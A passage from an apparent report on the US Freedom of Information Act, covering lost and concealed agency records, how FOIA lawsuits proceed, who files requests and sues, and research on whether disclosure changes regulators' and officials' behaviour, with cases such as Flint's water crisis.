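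Congress partly closed this gap in 1998. If an agency publicly cites research done under a federal grant to support an action with the force of law, it must now get the data from the researchers when someone requests it. The rule doesn't cover studies that companies pay for, which are much of what a drug or car regulator reads. It also wouldn't help someone investigating inaction, because a decision to leave a product alone generally doesn't have the force of law.

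Private firms that check companies on a regulator's behalf create a similar problem. PwC's reports on Facebook went to the FTC, so EPIC could request them. EPIC probably could not have obtained any notes that stayed in PwC's offices.

### Records that were never made or did not survive

The discussion so far assumes that a record exists. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, and officials who use a personal account for government business must copy their messages to an official account within 20 days. Requesters can do little if officials ignore these rules. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that an agency does not "withhold" a record that left its possession before the request arrived, even if someone removed it improperly.

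David Morens, a senior adviser at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, tried to evade FOIA requests. During the covid-19 pandemic, the government cancelled a grant for bat coronavirus research, some of which had gone to a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Morens and two others wanted the grant restored. They agreed in writing to use his Gmail account because they expected FOIA requests, according to a prosecutors' statement that Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge reprinted as *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty*. In a February 2021 message quoted by NOTUS, Morens wrote that "our foia lady" had taught him "how to make emails disappear".

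Morens told Congress that he had not tried to evade the law. In August 2026, he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the government, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). His institute funds research and regulates nothing, but an official at a regulator could conceal records in the same way. Prosecutors could prove his intent because he and his colleagues put the plan in writing. The charges followed an investigation by House Republicans, whose powers to demand documents went beyond those of any requester.

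Regulators also lose records through carelessness. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission reported in September 2025 that staff had wiped the government phone of Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, deleting almost a year of his text messages, from October 2022 to September 2023. Investigators recovered some of the messages from other people's phones, including a discussion of when to sue certain cryptocurrency platforms. The investigators blamed avoidable technical errors and did not accuse Gensler of hiding anything. Over the same period, the commission was fining banks and brokers for failing to keep their employees' messages.

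The EPA's inspector general found in 2016 that staff had saved as official records only 86 of about 3.1 million text messages from a single year. Most of the others were probably trivial or personal, but nobody can now check how many were about pollution. The auditors found no deliberate evasion.

Apps that delete messages automatically make such losses routine. In March 2025, senior national security officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat where some messages were set to disappear. The public learned of the chat only because one of the officials had added a journalist by mistake.

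Spoken decisions are even harder to trace. No request could show, for instance, whether unwritten advice influenced the FDA's choices on fentanyl. The best substitutes are calendars, phone logs and visitor records. These may show that a manager met with a carmaker the day before closing the file, and who else attended, but not what the manager said.

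## Suing for records

The FDA's reviews of antibiotics in animal feed, the PFAS emails and the mileage data behind NHTSA's 40% claim came out only after someone sued. A federal judge can order an agency to release records it has improperly withheld, but a suit takes about a year and a half on average, and very few requesters file one.

### When a requester may sue

A requester who gets a refusal on time must appeal within the agency before suing, but one who gets no answer by the deadline can go straight to court. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2013), the D.C. Circuit settled a long-running disagreement between agencies and requesters over what counts as an answer.

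On 7 March 2011, CREW asked the FEC for its commissioners' correspondence and calendars. The FEC acknowledged the request the next day and later agreed to release records in batches. CREW had received no records by 23 May, so it sued. The FEC released 835 pages in June and then argued that CREW should have appealed first, although it had not told CREW of any right to appeal until 23 June. The judges called the FEC's position a "Catch-22" because CREW couldn't appeal without a decision and, under that position, couldn't sue without an appeal.

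The judges ruled that a promise to release records later is not enough. By the deadline, the agency must have gathered and reviewed the documents, told the requester what it will release and what it will withhold and why, and explained the right to appeal. The FEC argued that no agency could fully process every request in 20 working days. The judges agreed, but said that an agency that misses the deadline loses only the right to insist on an internal appeal and can continue processing the request under the court's supervision.

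Requesters can also sue too soon. The Department of Justice cites rulings that dismissed suits filed before the agency's deadline, even when the deadline later passed without an answer. Some judges are more lenient. In October 2026, one let Public Citizen, which had sued prematurely, supplement its complaint, according to the Department's *Court Decisions Overview*.

### From complaint to judgment

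Suppose the journalist who wants the engineer's memo about the van's brakes decides to sue. Her complaint can be a few pages long, setting out what she asked for, when, and how the agency responded. The filing fee is about $400, and the government has 30 days to reply.

Almost all of what follows happens outside the courtroom. The judge usually tells both sides to file a joint status report every month or two, saying how many pages the agency has found and when it expects to release them. The two sides also negotiate a production schedule, typically a number of pages that the agency will review each month.

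An agency's schedule for reviewing records can matter more than any legal argument. In 2018, PEER described a suit over an audit of a conservation programme, in which the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported 712,957 potentially relevant pages. The inspector general's office offered to review 500 pages a month, a rate at which it would finish in 2135. In another suit, over records on radiation in drinking water, the EPA offered to review 1,000 of 50,000 documents a month, which would take more than four years. PEER accused the agencies of including useless material to slow the process, and the Agriculture Department had sent it thousands of printed pages of published regulations. But a broadly worded request can also slow the process, so a requester may gain more by narrowing the search terms than by arguing for a faster rate.

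If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides how quickly the agency must release the records. When Aaron Siri sued the FDA on behalf of a group of doctors and scientists for its files on Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine, the agency proposed releasing 500 pages a month. In January 2022, a federal judge in Texas ordered it to release 55,000 pages a month.

Once the agency has released everything it is willing to release, the two sides argue about the rest. The agency normally has to provide a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which law professor Robert Vaughn sought the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The government had claimed exemption so broadly that neither Vaughn nor the judge could test the claim without reading every page. The D.C. Circuit required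 an itemised justification.

An index can itself be useful evidence. The entry for the brake memo might give its date, author and recipient, and a description such as "recommendation on whether to investigate brake failures". The journalist could then show that a warning reached the head of the defects office before the fatal crash, even if she never reads the memo. Some indexes are less informative because courts sometimes let agencies describe records by category.

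Both sides then usually ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The agency relies on declarations, which are sworn statements by officials about how they searched and why they withheld records. The Act also allows the judge to read the disputed records in private, as one did with the 2019 memo to Attorney General Barr, but doesn't require it. Judges are more willing to do this when there are few records to read.

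### Why agencies' declarations usually prevail

On paper, the rules favour the requester. The agency must prove that an exemption applies, and the judge is supposed to decide the question afresh, without deferring to the agency.

Courts presume that officials write their declarations in good faith, and normally accept one that is reasonably detailed and plausible unless something in the record contradicts it. The journalist will struggle to contradict a description of a memo she has never read, and judges rarely let requesters question the official who wrote it. If a declaration is too vague, the judge often gives the agency another chance, as happened with the National Cancer Institute's claim about a journal's privacy practices.

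In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*, Ryan Mulvey argues that judges often decide cases on an "uncritical review of agency declarations", which he calls "functional deference". Mulvey, a lawyer who has proposed a specialist FOIA court, also objects to the government's argument that a court has no power to hear a case unless the requester first shows that the agency improperly withheld records. That would shift the burden of proof to the requester, who can't see the evidence. Three federal appeals courts have rejected the argument, but the Justice Department still makes it.

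Mulvey is right that requesters know too little to challenge most declarations. Judges also defer to declarations because the official who knows the file is often the only possible witness, and a judge can't recheck every redaction. Having judges read a random sample of the withheld pages would be a reasonable compromise. Otherwise, requesters have to find outside evidence, such as a released email that describes a withheld memo differently than the declaration does, or a second copy of the memo with different redactions.

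### Motions that change the timetable

An agency that can't keep up with requests may ask the judge to pause the case. The leading precedent is *Open America v. Watergate Special Prosecution Force* (1976), which concerned a request covering more than 38,000 pages, deep in the FBI's backlog. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the D.C. Circuit required the agency to show exceptional circumstances and due diligence in working through its queue. The agency could then have more time, unless there was an exceptional reason to put the person suing ahead of those who had asked earlier.

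Congress tightened this rule in 1996. A predictable workload no longer counts as exceptional unless the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog, according to the statutory text reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Open America Stays*. A requester's refusal to narrow the request or accept a later date can count in the agency's favour. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2013), a judge refused the FBI a fourteen-month pause in a suit about cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts so that police can locate a phone.

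Most large agencies' backlogs are growing, so they should find it hard to get a pause by citing ordinary overwork. Whether staff cuts justify one is less settled. NOTUS cites a Washington Post finding that agencies had blamed cuts for their slower FOIA work in at least 26 court cases. Losing half the FOIA staff in a few months is more unusual than a predictable workload. But the government chose to make those cuts, and a judge who accepted the excuse would be letting it create its own exceptional circumstances.

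A requester who needs records quickly can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the case is decided. She must show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm if she has to wait, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. The parties usually argue about irreparable harm, and judges want to know what event would make the records useless if they arrived afterwards.

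In September 2019, the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, filed requests for records about suspended military aid to Ukraine. That November, a judge ordered the government to release them within weeks because the House was considering whether to impeach President Trump over the matter. The government met the deadline but blacked out much of what it released, since an injunction speeds up the review without removing any exemption.

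A request about a product still on sale might meet this test if a recall decision or a hearing were close, but a request about a regulator's inaction ten years ago almost certainly wouldn't. Winning doesn't guarantee quick disclosure either. FOIA Advisor (2025) noted a March 2025 order for DOGE to disclose information to CREW, and the two sides are still in court 21 months later.

### How many suits, and who wins

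The U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit* gives the number of FOIA suits filed in each year ending 30 September. The number of requests comes from the Department of Justice, and the last column is the ratio of the two.

| Year | Suits filed | Requests received | Requests per suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 641 | 838,164 | 1,308 |
| 2022 | 775 | 928,353 | 1,198 |
| 2023 | 846 | 1,199,699 | 1,418 |
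| 2024 | 959 | 1,501,432 | 1,566 |
| 2025 | 961 | 1,707,197 | 1,776 |

Suits rose by half over the period while requests doubled. Many of the extra requests were for immigration files, so the slower growth in suits doesn't prove that people have become less willing to sue. The pandemic had also depressed the 2021 figure for suits, which makes their growth look slightly larger.

Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal Freedom of Information Act Litigation Over a Decade* (2025) counts about 7,000 suits in ten years, more than half of them in Washington, D.C. They lasted 554 days on average. The court data behind that figure don't show who won.

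Paul Verkuil, a law professor, found in 2002 that judges had upheld agencies in about 90% of the FOIA cases they decided in the 1990s. Anne Weismann, then CREW's chief FOIA counsel, also thought the government won far more often than it lost. But many requesters get records without a ruling, because the agency releases them once someone sues. CREW received its 835 pages a month after suing the FEC, although the FEC had already started work on them. A requester can therefore lose in court after getting most of what she wanted.

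### NHTSA's record

NHTSA has done much worse than that. *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019) reports 12 suits for the agency's records since 2007. Three were still pending in early 2019. The other nine, including Whitfield's over Autosteer, had ended in rulings or settlements that required NHTSA to produce records.

Whitfield and Sean Kane, who runs Safety Research & Strategies, filed seven of those nine. Both know the agency's files well and probably chose strong cases, so NHTSA's other refusals may have been easier to defend. A settlement that produces records may also leave out some of what the requester wanted. Still, an agency that loses all nine cases is either judging its exemptions badly or refusing requests without much thought about whether a court would agree.

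David Sobel, who represented Whitfield and most of the other plaintiffs, told Wolfe he didn't fully understand why NHTSA kept fighting. He thought resisting had made the Tesla episode look worse than an early release would have.

### What a refusal costs

One explanation is that an agency risks little by refusing a request. In fiscal 2017, NHTSA received 337 new requests and fully denied about 51% of requests, up from 36% in 2012. That suggests roughly 170 refusals, while the agency is sued about once a year on average. Many of the refusals may have been correct, but an agency that is almost never sued has little reason to check whether they were. Refusing may even save it work, as Wolfe points out, because most people who are refused give up.

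NHTSA was also short of staff. It had the equivalent of about five full-time FOIA employees in 2012 and six in 2017, while the average age of its pending complex requests rose from 58 days to 440. Refusing a request under Exemption 4 takes less work than reviewing a carmaker's file line by line.

A requester who "substantially prevails" in court can ask the judge to make the agency pay her attorney's fees. Since 2007, requesters have been able to do this even if the agency released the records because of the suit without waiting for an order, and agencies have had to pay the fees from their own budgets. The judge still decides whether an award is justified, considering the benefit to the public, any commercial interest the requester had, and whether the agency's position was reasonable. Requesters who represent themselves can't recover attorney's fees.

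Kane's firm collected $49,493 in fees and costs from its NHTSA cases over a decade, or about $5,000 a year. An amount that small is unlikely to worry a federal agency, and a lawyer who takes such a case may wait years to be paid.

### Who sues

People who sue therefore tend to have a lawyer on staff, a lawyer willing to work for free, or a professional reason to persist. Whitfield and Kane had both worked for lawyers who sue carmakers, though they told Wolfe that no client had paid for their FOIA suits.

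The most frequent plaintiff is Judicial Watch, a conservative group that filed 410 suits in the decade Law Street Media studied, more than twice as many as American Oversight in second place. Judicial Watch cites a Syracuse University finding that it had brought one in five of the FOIA suits filed by nonprofit groups since 2001. Its 410 suits are only about 6% of the 7,000 total, so these groups don't account for most litigation. But they can afford to sue repeatedly, and several of the most active mainly investigate politicians and senior officials.

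This affects which regulatory failures come to light. A failure that interests a well-funded group, such as the one in the PFAS emails, has a good chance of reaching a judge, but a pattern of ignored complaints about a cheap space heater may not, even if the heater has injured more people. Local newspapers and injured families can sometimes get free help from university law clinics or the Reporters Committee, but those lawyers have to turn cases away too. Adam Marshall writes for the Knight First Amendment Institute that many reporters have stopped using the Act for any project with a shorter deadline than a book.

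### What suits cost everyone else

Agencies reported spending $50.7 million on FOIA litigation in fiscal 2025, up from $31.3 million ten years earlier, according to the Department of Justice. That was 7.67% of their total FOIA costs. It works out to roughly $53,000 for each of the year's 961 new suits, compared with about $370 to process an ordinary request. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the requests that lead to lawsuits are usually much harder than a request for an immigration file, but a single suit still uses resources that could have answered many requests.

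Litigation takes staff time as well as money. The employees who redact records also have to draft the Vaughn index, help with the declarations and meet the monthly page quota. The Department of Justice (2025) listed the effect of litigation on processing among the challenges its FOIA offices faced.

Suing can also move one requester ahead of people who asked first. A judge can hold an agency in contempt for missing a court-ordered deadline, but missing the statutory deadline carries no comparable penalty. An understaffed agency will therefore handle the request in litigation before the others in the queue, which gives other requesters a reason to sue too. The judges in *Open America* were trying to prevent this, but preventing it means making people keep waiting, even someone whose response was legally due two years ago.

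An order in one FOIA suit can affect others. After the Texas judge in the vaccine case ordered the FDA to produce 55,000 pages a month, the agency cited that order and a similar one when it asked judges in other FOIA suits for more time.

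## Whether disclosure changes what regulators do

A requester who wins in court gets records, but other people decide what to do about them. The FDA tightened its fentanyl programme more than two years after researchers showed its advisers the files, while its voluntary plan on farm antibiotics came before the disclosure in that case. Single cases like these rarely show whether a request changed anything, so scholars have looked for patterns across many requests, agencies and states.

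### Who makes the requests

Congress expected journalists to be among the Act's main users. To see who actually uses it, the law professor Margaret Kwoka (2016), in *FOIA, Inc*, asked nearly two dozen agencies for their own request logs. Each had reported more than 1,000 requests in fiscal 2013. Only six sent complete data in a usable form, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, and Kwoka sorted their requests by type of requester:

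| Agency | Requests | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency | 4,420 | 96% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 9,737 | 79% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 10,167 | 75% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 12,091 | 69% |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,198 | Just over a third |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1,538 | About a third |

In a later presentation, Kwoka (2022) gave similar shares for three safety regulators: 70% at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 75% at the CPSC and 85% at the Mine Safety and Health Administration.

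The six agencies are not a random sample, and agencies sometimes mislabel requesters. The SEC had classified 2,498 requests from a firm called SECProbes as news media requests, but Kwoka found that the firm was a commercial business. Without those requests, the news media made 309 requests to the SEC, or 2.6% of the total.

Journalists make fewer than 3% of FOIA requests across the government, Kwoka writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*. An earlier study that Kwoka cites put their share at 6% in 2006. The lower share doesn't prove that journalists make fewer requests than they used to, because requests for immigration files have increased the total. The share also varies a lot between agencies, and was 12% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

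Much of the commercial demand is for routine records. Consultants ask the EPA whether a property is contaminated before a client buys it. Resellers request Form 483s from the FDA and sell access to them. Inspectors use these forms to list the problems they found at a factory. One reseller charged $997 for a year's subscription. The drug maker Merck filed 373 requests with the FDA, and more than 80% of them were about what other people had requested.

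Commercial requesters pay very little of the cost of FOIA. Kwoka's *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016) reports that the FDA spent $33.6 million on FOIA in fiscal 2013 and recovered about $328,000 from them. She argues that they slow down everyone else's requests, and that agencies train their staff for the most common kind of request. At the immigration agency with the most requests, most of the 250 or so processors handle only immigration files and aren't trained to answer a reporter. Jotwell's reviewer considers the argument that commercial requests crowd out others more contested than the counts. Congress might also give FOIA offices less money if the commercial requests went away.

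Commercial requesters can also learn about regulatory failures. *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution* (Cordis, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that hedge funds have made unusually high returns using records they requested from the FDA. These records therefore contain important information, but an investor who learns that a factory failed its inspection can profit by selling the company's shares and has no particular reason to warn patients.

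Cuillier and Wagner (2025), in *The document divide*, surveyed 330 Americans who make records requests and found them whiter, older, richer, better educated and more often male than the general population. Fewer people may therefore request records about a hazard that mostly affects poor tenants.

### Corruption convictions and ration cards

The best-known American study of the effects of records laws concerns corruption. Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, compared state and local officials' corruption convictions before and after their states replaced weak records laws with strong ones. Twelve states made this change between 1987 and 2003, according to CT by the Numbers' *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds* (2014). Conviction rates roughly doubled after the change and then declined. Cordis and Warren attribute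 the doubling to better detection and the decline to deterrence, and estimate that officials committed about 20% fewer corrupt acts.

Nobody can count corrupt acts directly, so the 20% estimate is an inference from how convictions rose and fell. A big scandal could produce much the same pattern if embarrassed legislators passed a stronger law, prosecutors went after the officials involved, and both lost interest a few years later. Cordis and Warren found no similar change in convictions of federal officials, whom the state laws don't cover. That only partly answers the objection, because a scandal in a state capitol wouldn't send prosecutors after federal officials either.

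More recent work casts some doubt on how much a law's wording matters. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, used data on 99,396 requests filed through MuckRock, a website that lets people send the same request to many agencies at once. For 21,754 of the state and local requests, they could compare how different agencies answered essentially the same question from the same person. Agencies in states with more corruption convictions refused more often. The strength of the written law, on a measure from Cordis and Warren, made almost no difference.

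This weakens Cordis and Warren's conclusion but does not refute it, since a stronger law might encourage more people to file requests even if it does not change the odds of refusal.

Fisman and colleagues also found that, on average, an approaching election had no effect on how officials responded to requests. In the most corrupt quarter of states, though, officials were about 11 percentage points more likely to refuse a request or delay it until after the vote, compared with a usual rate of 37%. In ProMarket's *State Corruption Influences Government Transparency During Elections* (2026), the three economists conclude that a law's effect depends less on its requirements than on how officials use their discretion.

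Both studies rely on convictions, which also depend on how hard prosecutors look for corruption. The economist Jeffrey Milyo found that a set of Justice Department figures used in earlier corruption research was inconsistent over time, according to Route Fifty's *Is Public Corruption Becoming More or Less Common in the U.S.?* (2016).

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers control who files a request. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is transparency an effective anti-corruption strategy?*, recruited about 100 slum dwellers in New Delhi who qualified for ration cards, which entitle the holder to free or cheap food. Officials often expected a bribe. The researchers divided the applicants into four groups, with these results, as Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light* reports them:

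| What the applicant did | Wait for a card |
|---|---|
| Paid a $20 bribe through a middleman | 82 days on average |
| Filed a 25-cent information request about the application | 120 days on average |
| Added a letter of support from a local charity | Most still waiting after a year |
| Nothing extra | Most still waiting after a year |

With about 25 people in each group, the averages are rough, but a gap of months is hard to attribute to chance. The requests sped up clerks who already knew what they were supposed to do. India's law also allows an information commission to fine an official personally for ignoring a request, and Cordis and Warren found larger effects where state laws made officials liable. The federal Act almost never penalizes individual officials. A regulator deciding whether a brake defect justifies a recall also has to weigh evidence, so a request can't simply speed up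 the decision as it might a ration card.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Testing Transparency*, Daniels, Buntaine and Bangerter (2020) ran two randomised trials in Uganda to test whether more open administration would increase public participation and official accountability. Almost none of their measurements showed a significant effect. Limited oversight followed when the trials exposed corruption, and the researchers concluded that disclosure works only if institutions act on what it reveals. Fisman and colleagues mention a study of foreign aid that fits this view. Development projects did better after the donor adopted an access-to-information policy, but only where people could appeal against a refusal.

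### Banks, factories and mines

A study of banking comes closest to measuring how disclosure changes a regulator's own behaviour. American bank regulators generally kept their enforcement orders secret until 1989, when Congress required them to publish the orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could also see. The change was larger in counties where more people read newspapers. Regulators probably changed because they were concerned for their reputations, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

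Acting late on a known problem is a form of regulatory failure, so this result bears directly on the question. But Congress changed the rule during the savings and loan crisis, when lenders were collapsing across the country and regulators had strong reasons to be tougher anyway. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for that and their results held, but no test can fully separate the effect of the rule change from that of the crisis. It's also unclear whether the public was better off. The orders became more complex and more formulaic, large depositors withdrew money from the banks named in them, and banks failed faster even though their finances had improved on paper.

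Regulators had to publish those orders whether or not anyone asked for them. In 2004, the SEC likewise began automatically publishing its reviews of companies' filings. The business school IESE describes research finding that investors got more accurate information as a result. Both studies support automatic publication more than a right to request records.

Cordis and colleagues' pollution study concerns records requests, but it measures factories' emissions rather than regulators' actions. They scored each state's records law from 1 to 9 and followed the toxic emissions of publicly traded companies from 1991 to 2020. When a state's score rose by one point, a company's emissions there fell by about 5%. Where factories were just across a state border from each other, those on the side with the stronger law emitted less. State environmental agencies also received more requests where the law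 was stronger.

The border comparison makes the result more convincing because neighbouring factories share a local economy. But the companies report their own emissions, and Fisman and colleagues' finding about written laws applies here too. The explanation also seems unsettled. In 2025, Cordis and colleagues found the effect mainly in states where cutting pollution is expensive, but a 2022 conference abstract, *Freedom of Information and Industrial Pollution*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the work, reported it where cutting pollution is cheap. Even if the 5% figure is right, companies may have cut emissions because they feared their neighbours, without any change in how regulators behaved.

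Cordis and colleagues cite a study of mining which found that injuries fell after Congress made mine owners include safety violations in their financial reports, apparently because more people then saw the information. They also cite the published report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, which gave hospitals an incentive to turn away the sickest patients. A regulator that expects the public to judge it by its number of open investigations might similarly open fewer.

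### Whether other checks would be enough

In "The Freedom of Information Act Has No Clothes" (1982), Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, argued that the Act wasn't worth its cost and called it "the Sistine Chapel of Cost-Benefit Analysis Ignored". He mostly blamed the 1974 amendments, which he said had cost far more than Congress expected while giving businesses a cheap way to get information. He also argued that the major scandals of the time, including Watergate and the FBI's secret campaign against political groups, had come out through ordinary democratic checks, such as Congress and the courts, with almost no help from FOIA requests.

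The FBI example is a poor one for Scalia's argument, because documents obtained through a FOIA lawsuit helped prompt the congressional inquiry he credited. In 1971, burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies to reporters. One page contained an unexplained code word, COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, asked for the records behind it, sued under FOIA when the government refused, and won.

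Seth Kreimer, another law professor, used cases like this to make a general reply in "The Freedom of Information Act and the Ecology of Transparency" (2008). He argued that it makes little sense to ask what requests achieve on their own. Outsiders learn from a leak what to ask for, a request produces official copies, a judge orders the release of more, and inspectors general, Congress and the press use the results. His main examples came from the war on terror, including the treatment of prisoners. He also pointed out that career officials keep records their political superiors might not want kept.

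Several of the statistical studies are consistent with Kreimer's view. Cordis and Warren's effects were larger where the media covered state government more intensely, and the bank regulators changed most where more people read newspapers. In *Dark deserts*, Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier (2025) found that states with fewer newspapers for their size comply worse with their own records laws. That last finding is only a correlation, and poor states may have both fewer newspapers and weaker agencies.

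Kreimer's argument is hard to disprove, however, because if every request is part of a larger system, a defender can always credit a request with some of what the system achieves. A fair test has to separate what each part contributed, and the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, makes that possible.

### What requests revealed in Flint

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, which was being run by a state-appointed manager, began drawing its drinking water from the local river to save money. The state's Department of Environmental Quality did not require the city to treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the tap water. Residents complained for more than a year while officials told them the water was safe.

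The main facts came out in this order:

| When | What the public learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Flint wasn't treating its water for corrosion, and one home had extremely high lead levels | A leaked memo by Miguel Del Toral, an EPA scientist |
| August and September 2015 | Many other homes had high lead levels | Tests by residents and Virginia Tech researchers |
| September 2015 | The share of young children with raised lead in their blood had roughly doubled | Hospital records that Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, analysed |
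| Later in 2015 | Officials had dropped two high samples from a city lead report, and state health staff had seen children's blood lead rise | State records requests, several of them by the Virginia Tech team and Curt Guyette, a journalist at the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan |

By the time Flint returned to Detroit's water system in October 2015, Del Toral's memo, the water tests and the blood data had established the danger. Cordis and colleagues credit records requests with exposing the lack of corrosion control, but Del Toral had described it in the memo, which Guyette published after a resident gave him a copy.

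A request for that memo might well have failed. The EPA's regional head told Flint's mayor that it was a preliminary draft that should not have left the agency, which is roughly how an agency would begin a claim under Exemption 5. Its lead measurements were facts and should have been public, but a requester could have waited months for them.

The requests showed that officials had information they did not share or act on. Without that evidence, the case could have passed for an honest technical mistake. Excluding the two high samples lowered the city's lead result from above the federal action level of 15 parts per billion to 11. The health department's internal analysis dated from July 2015, two months before the state publicly disputed Hanna-Attisha's findings. Water tests would not have revealed either fact.

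In Flint, Scalia's argument fits how the danger was discovered, and Kreimer's fits how responsibility was established. The requesters knew what to ask for largely because of the leak and the tests, and other institutions then used what the requesters found. The environmental department's director resigned in December 2015, on the day the governor's own task force blamed his department. Requests could not compel the governor's office to release records, because Michigan's law exempted it. Governor Rick Snyder released his emails about Flint voluntarily in January 2016, under heavy public pressure.

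### Who bears the burden

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argues in "Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act" (2017) that the Act burdens agencies that regulate business the most and those that conduct surveillance and war the least. Courts defer to security agencies, which can also classify their records. Food and environmental regulators have fewer ways to resist requests, and the companies they oversee can use requests to look for weaknesses in their cases or to keep their staff busy. Those companies don't have to answer such requests themselves. Pozen concludes that a law many people regard as progressive often helps opponents of regulation.

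Kwoka's counts support part of this, since businesses make most of the requests at several regulators. But a commercial request isn't necessarily hostile. A consultant who requests EPA records on a building site isn't opposing the EPA, and a company that resells inspection records depends on the FDA continuing to inspect factories. Kwoka categorized requests by who made them, so the counts can't show whether a request slowed or weakened a rule.

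Many of the best-documented disclosures also came from requests by people who wanted more regulation. NRDC wanted the FDA to restrict antibiotics, and UCS wanted the EPA to act on science the agency disliked. Exemption 4 protects companies' secrets from these groups too, which supports Pozen's point that the law treats public and private power differently. His argument seems strongest on how the public reacts to disclosures. A file showing that an inspector ignored a filthy factory can persuade one reader that the agency needs more inspectors and another that the agency should be shut down.

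### Publishing records without a request

Pozen and Kwoka both want agencies to publish more records before anyone asks. Kwoka argues on practical grounds that if thousands of people request the same type of record, one database could replace those requests, free up staff and give everyone the same access as the resellers' customers.

How well publishing records before anyone requests them works depends on the record. The EPA estimated that 80% of its requests had been for environmental records about a particular address, so it built a search tool called MyProperty that provides the same information without a request. SEC staff once proposed automatically publishing company exhibits when their confidentiality expired, usually after ten years, but the agency didn't have the resources.

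Publishing all of the FDA's factory inspection forms, called Form 483s, would be harder. The agency issued 10,000 to 12,000 a year, and people requested only 25% to 35% of them. It released 93% of the requested forms in full, but staff had to read every one to find the few with confidential information. To publish them all, staff would have to review roughly three to four times as many.

The Act has always required agencies to make some records available without a request, including final opinions, policy statements and staff manuals. In 1996, Congress added a duty to post online released records that other people were likely to request. Winders (2018), in *Fulfilling the Promise of EFOIA's Affirmative Disclosure Mandate*, calls compliance "spotty at best". She worked for the PETA Foundation, an animal rights group that often requests such records, so she had a stake in compliance. Her main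 example is the Department of Agriculture, which took thousands of animal welfare inspection records off its website in early 2017. Congress later made the department restore them.

The duty to publish records is also hard to enforce. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit held that a judge can order an agency to give records to the person suing but can't order it to publish them for everyone. Federal appeals courts in San Francisco and New York have since disagreed, so whether a judge can order publication depends on where the requester sues.

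Official counts of proactively disclosed records don't measure whether anyone wanted them, and a few offices account for most of the total. Agencies posted about 253 million records in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice, and about 98% came from offices at the National Archives, the Commerce Department and the FCC. FOIA offices, which handle the frequently requested records, posted 4.2 million, more than twice as many as the year before. The EPA alone posted over three-quarters of those. Twenty-five of the 117 agencies posted nothing and told the Justice Department they had nothing that qualified.

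Automatic publication would have helped more with some of the failures in earlier sections than with others. If FSIS had posted the Jarratt plant's inspection reports as inspectors wrote them, a supermarket's buyer could have read about the mould before the outbreak. But no agency would have posted the White House aide's email about PFAS. Requests would still be necessary, because an agency that decides what to publish will seldom choose documents that embarrass it.

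For those requests, Kwoka proposes an independent commission that could order agencies to release records, a power OGIS lacks. Her model is Mexico's commission, which had about 800 staff and decided some 20,000 cases a year, more than three-quarters of them at least partly in the requester's favor. Journalists there told her that appealing was quick and easy. Mexico abolished the commission in 2025 and gave most of its work to a government ministry, so legal independence may not protect a body that regularly rules against the government.

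### What $661 million buys

Agencies spent $661.4 million on FOIA in fiscal 2025, about $2 per person in the country, or roughly one cent of every $100 the federal government spent.

Most of that $661 million has nothing to do with exposing regulators. If journalists make 3% of requests and each of theirs costs ten times as much as anyone else's, they account for about $156 million. Much of the rest pays for people to see their own files, and the contents can determine whether someone avoids deportation. Dividing the full amount by the number of scandals uncovered would therefore overstate the cost of uncovering each one.

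The benefits are much harder to add up. Cuillier (2019) cites a study of journalism contest entries in which 70 percent of the stories led to substantive change, and an estimate that each dollar spent on records-based investigative reporting has returned about $300 to society. But reporters enter their best work in contests, so the first figure leaves out most of what they tried. The economist James Hamilton based the second on investigations that had succeeded. Neither figure includes requests that took years and turned up nothing.

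The same problem affects any list of well-known cases, including the ones in this report. People seldom write about the hundreds of requests that produced a blank page or an unremarkable inspection record, so readers may overestimate how often requests work and how often regulators fail.

The evidence also understates the benefits of disclosure. When an inspector writes up a violation properly because a reporter might one day read it, nobody records the failure this prevents. Cordis and Warren's 20% figure is an attempt to estimate this kind of deterrence, but no comparable estimate is available for federal regulators. Disclosure can also do harm that goes unrecorded, as when an official decides not to put frank advice in writing.

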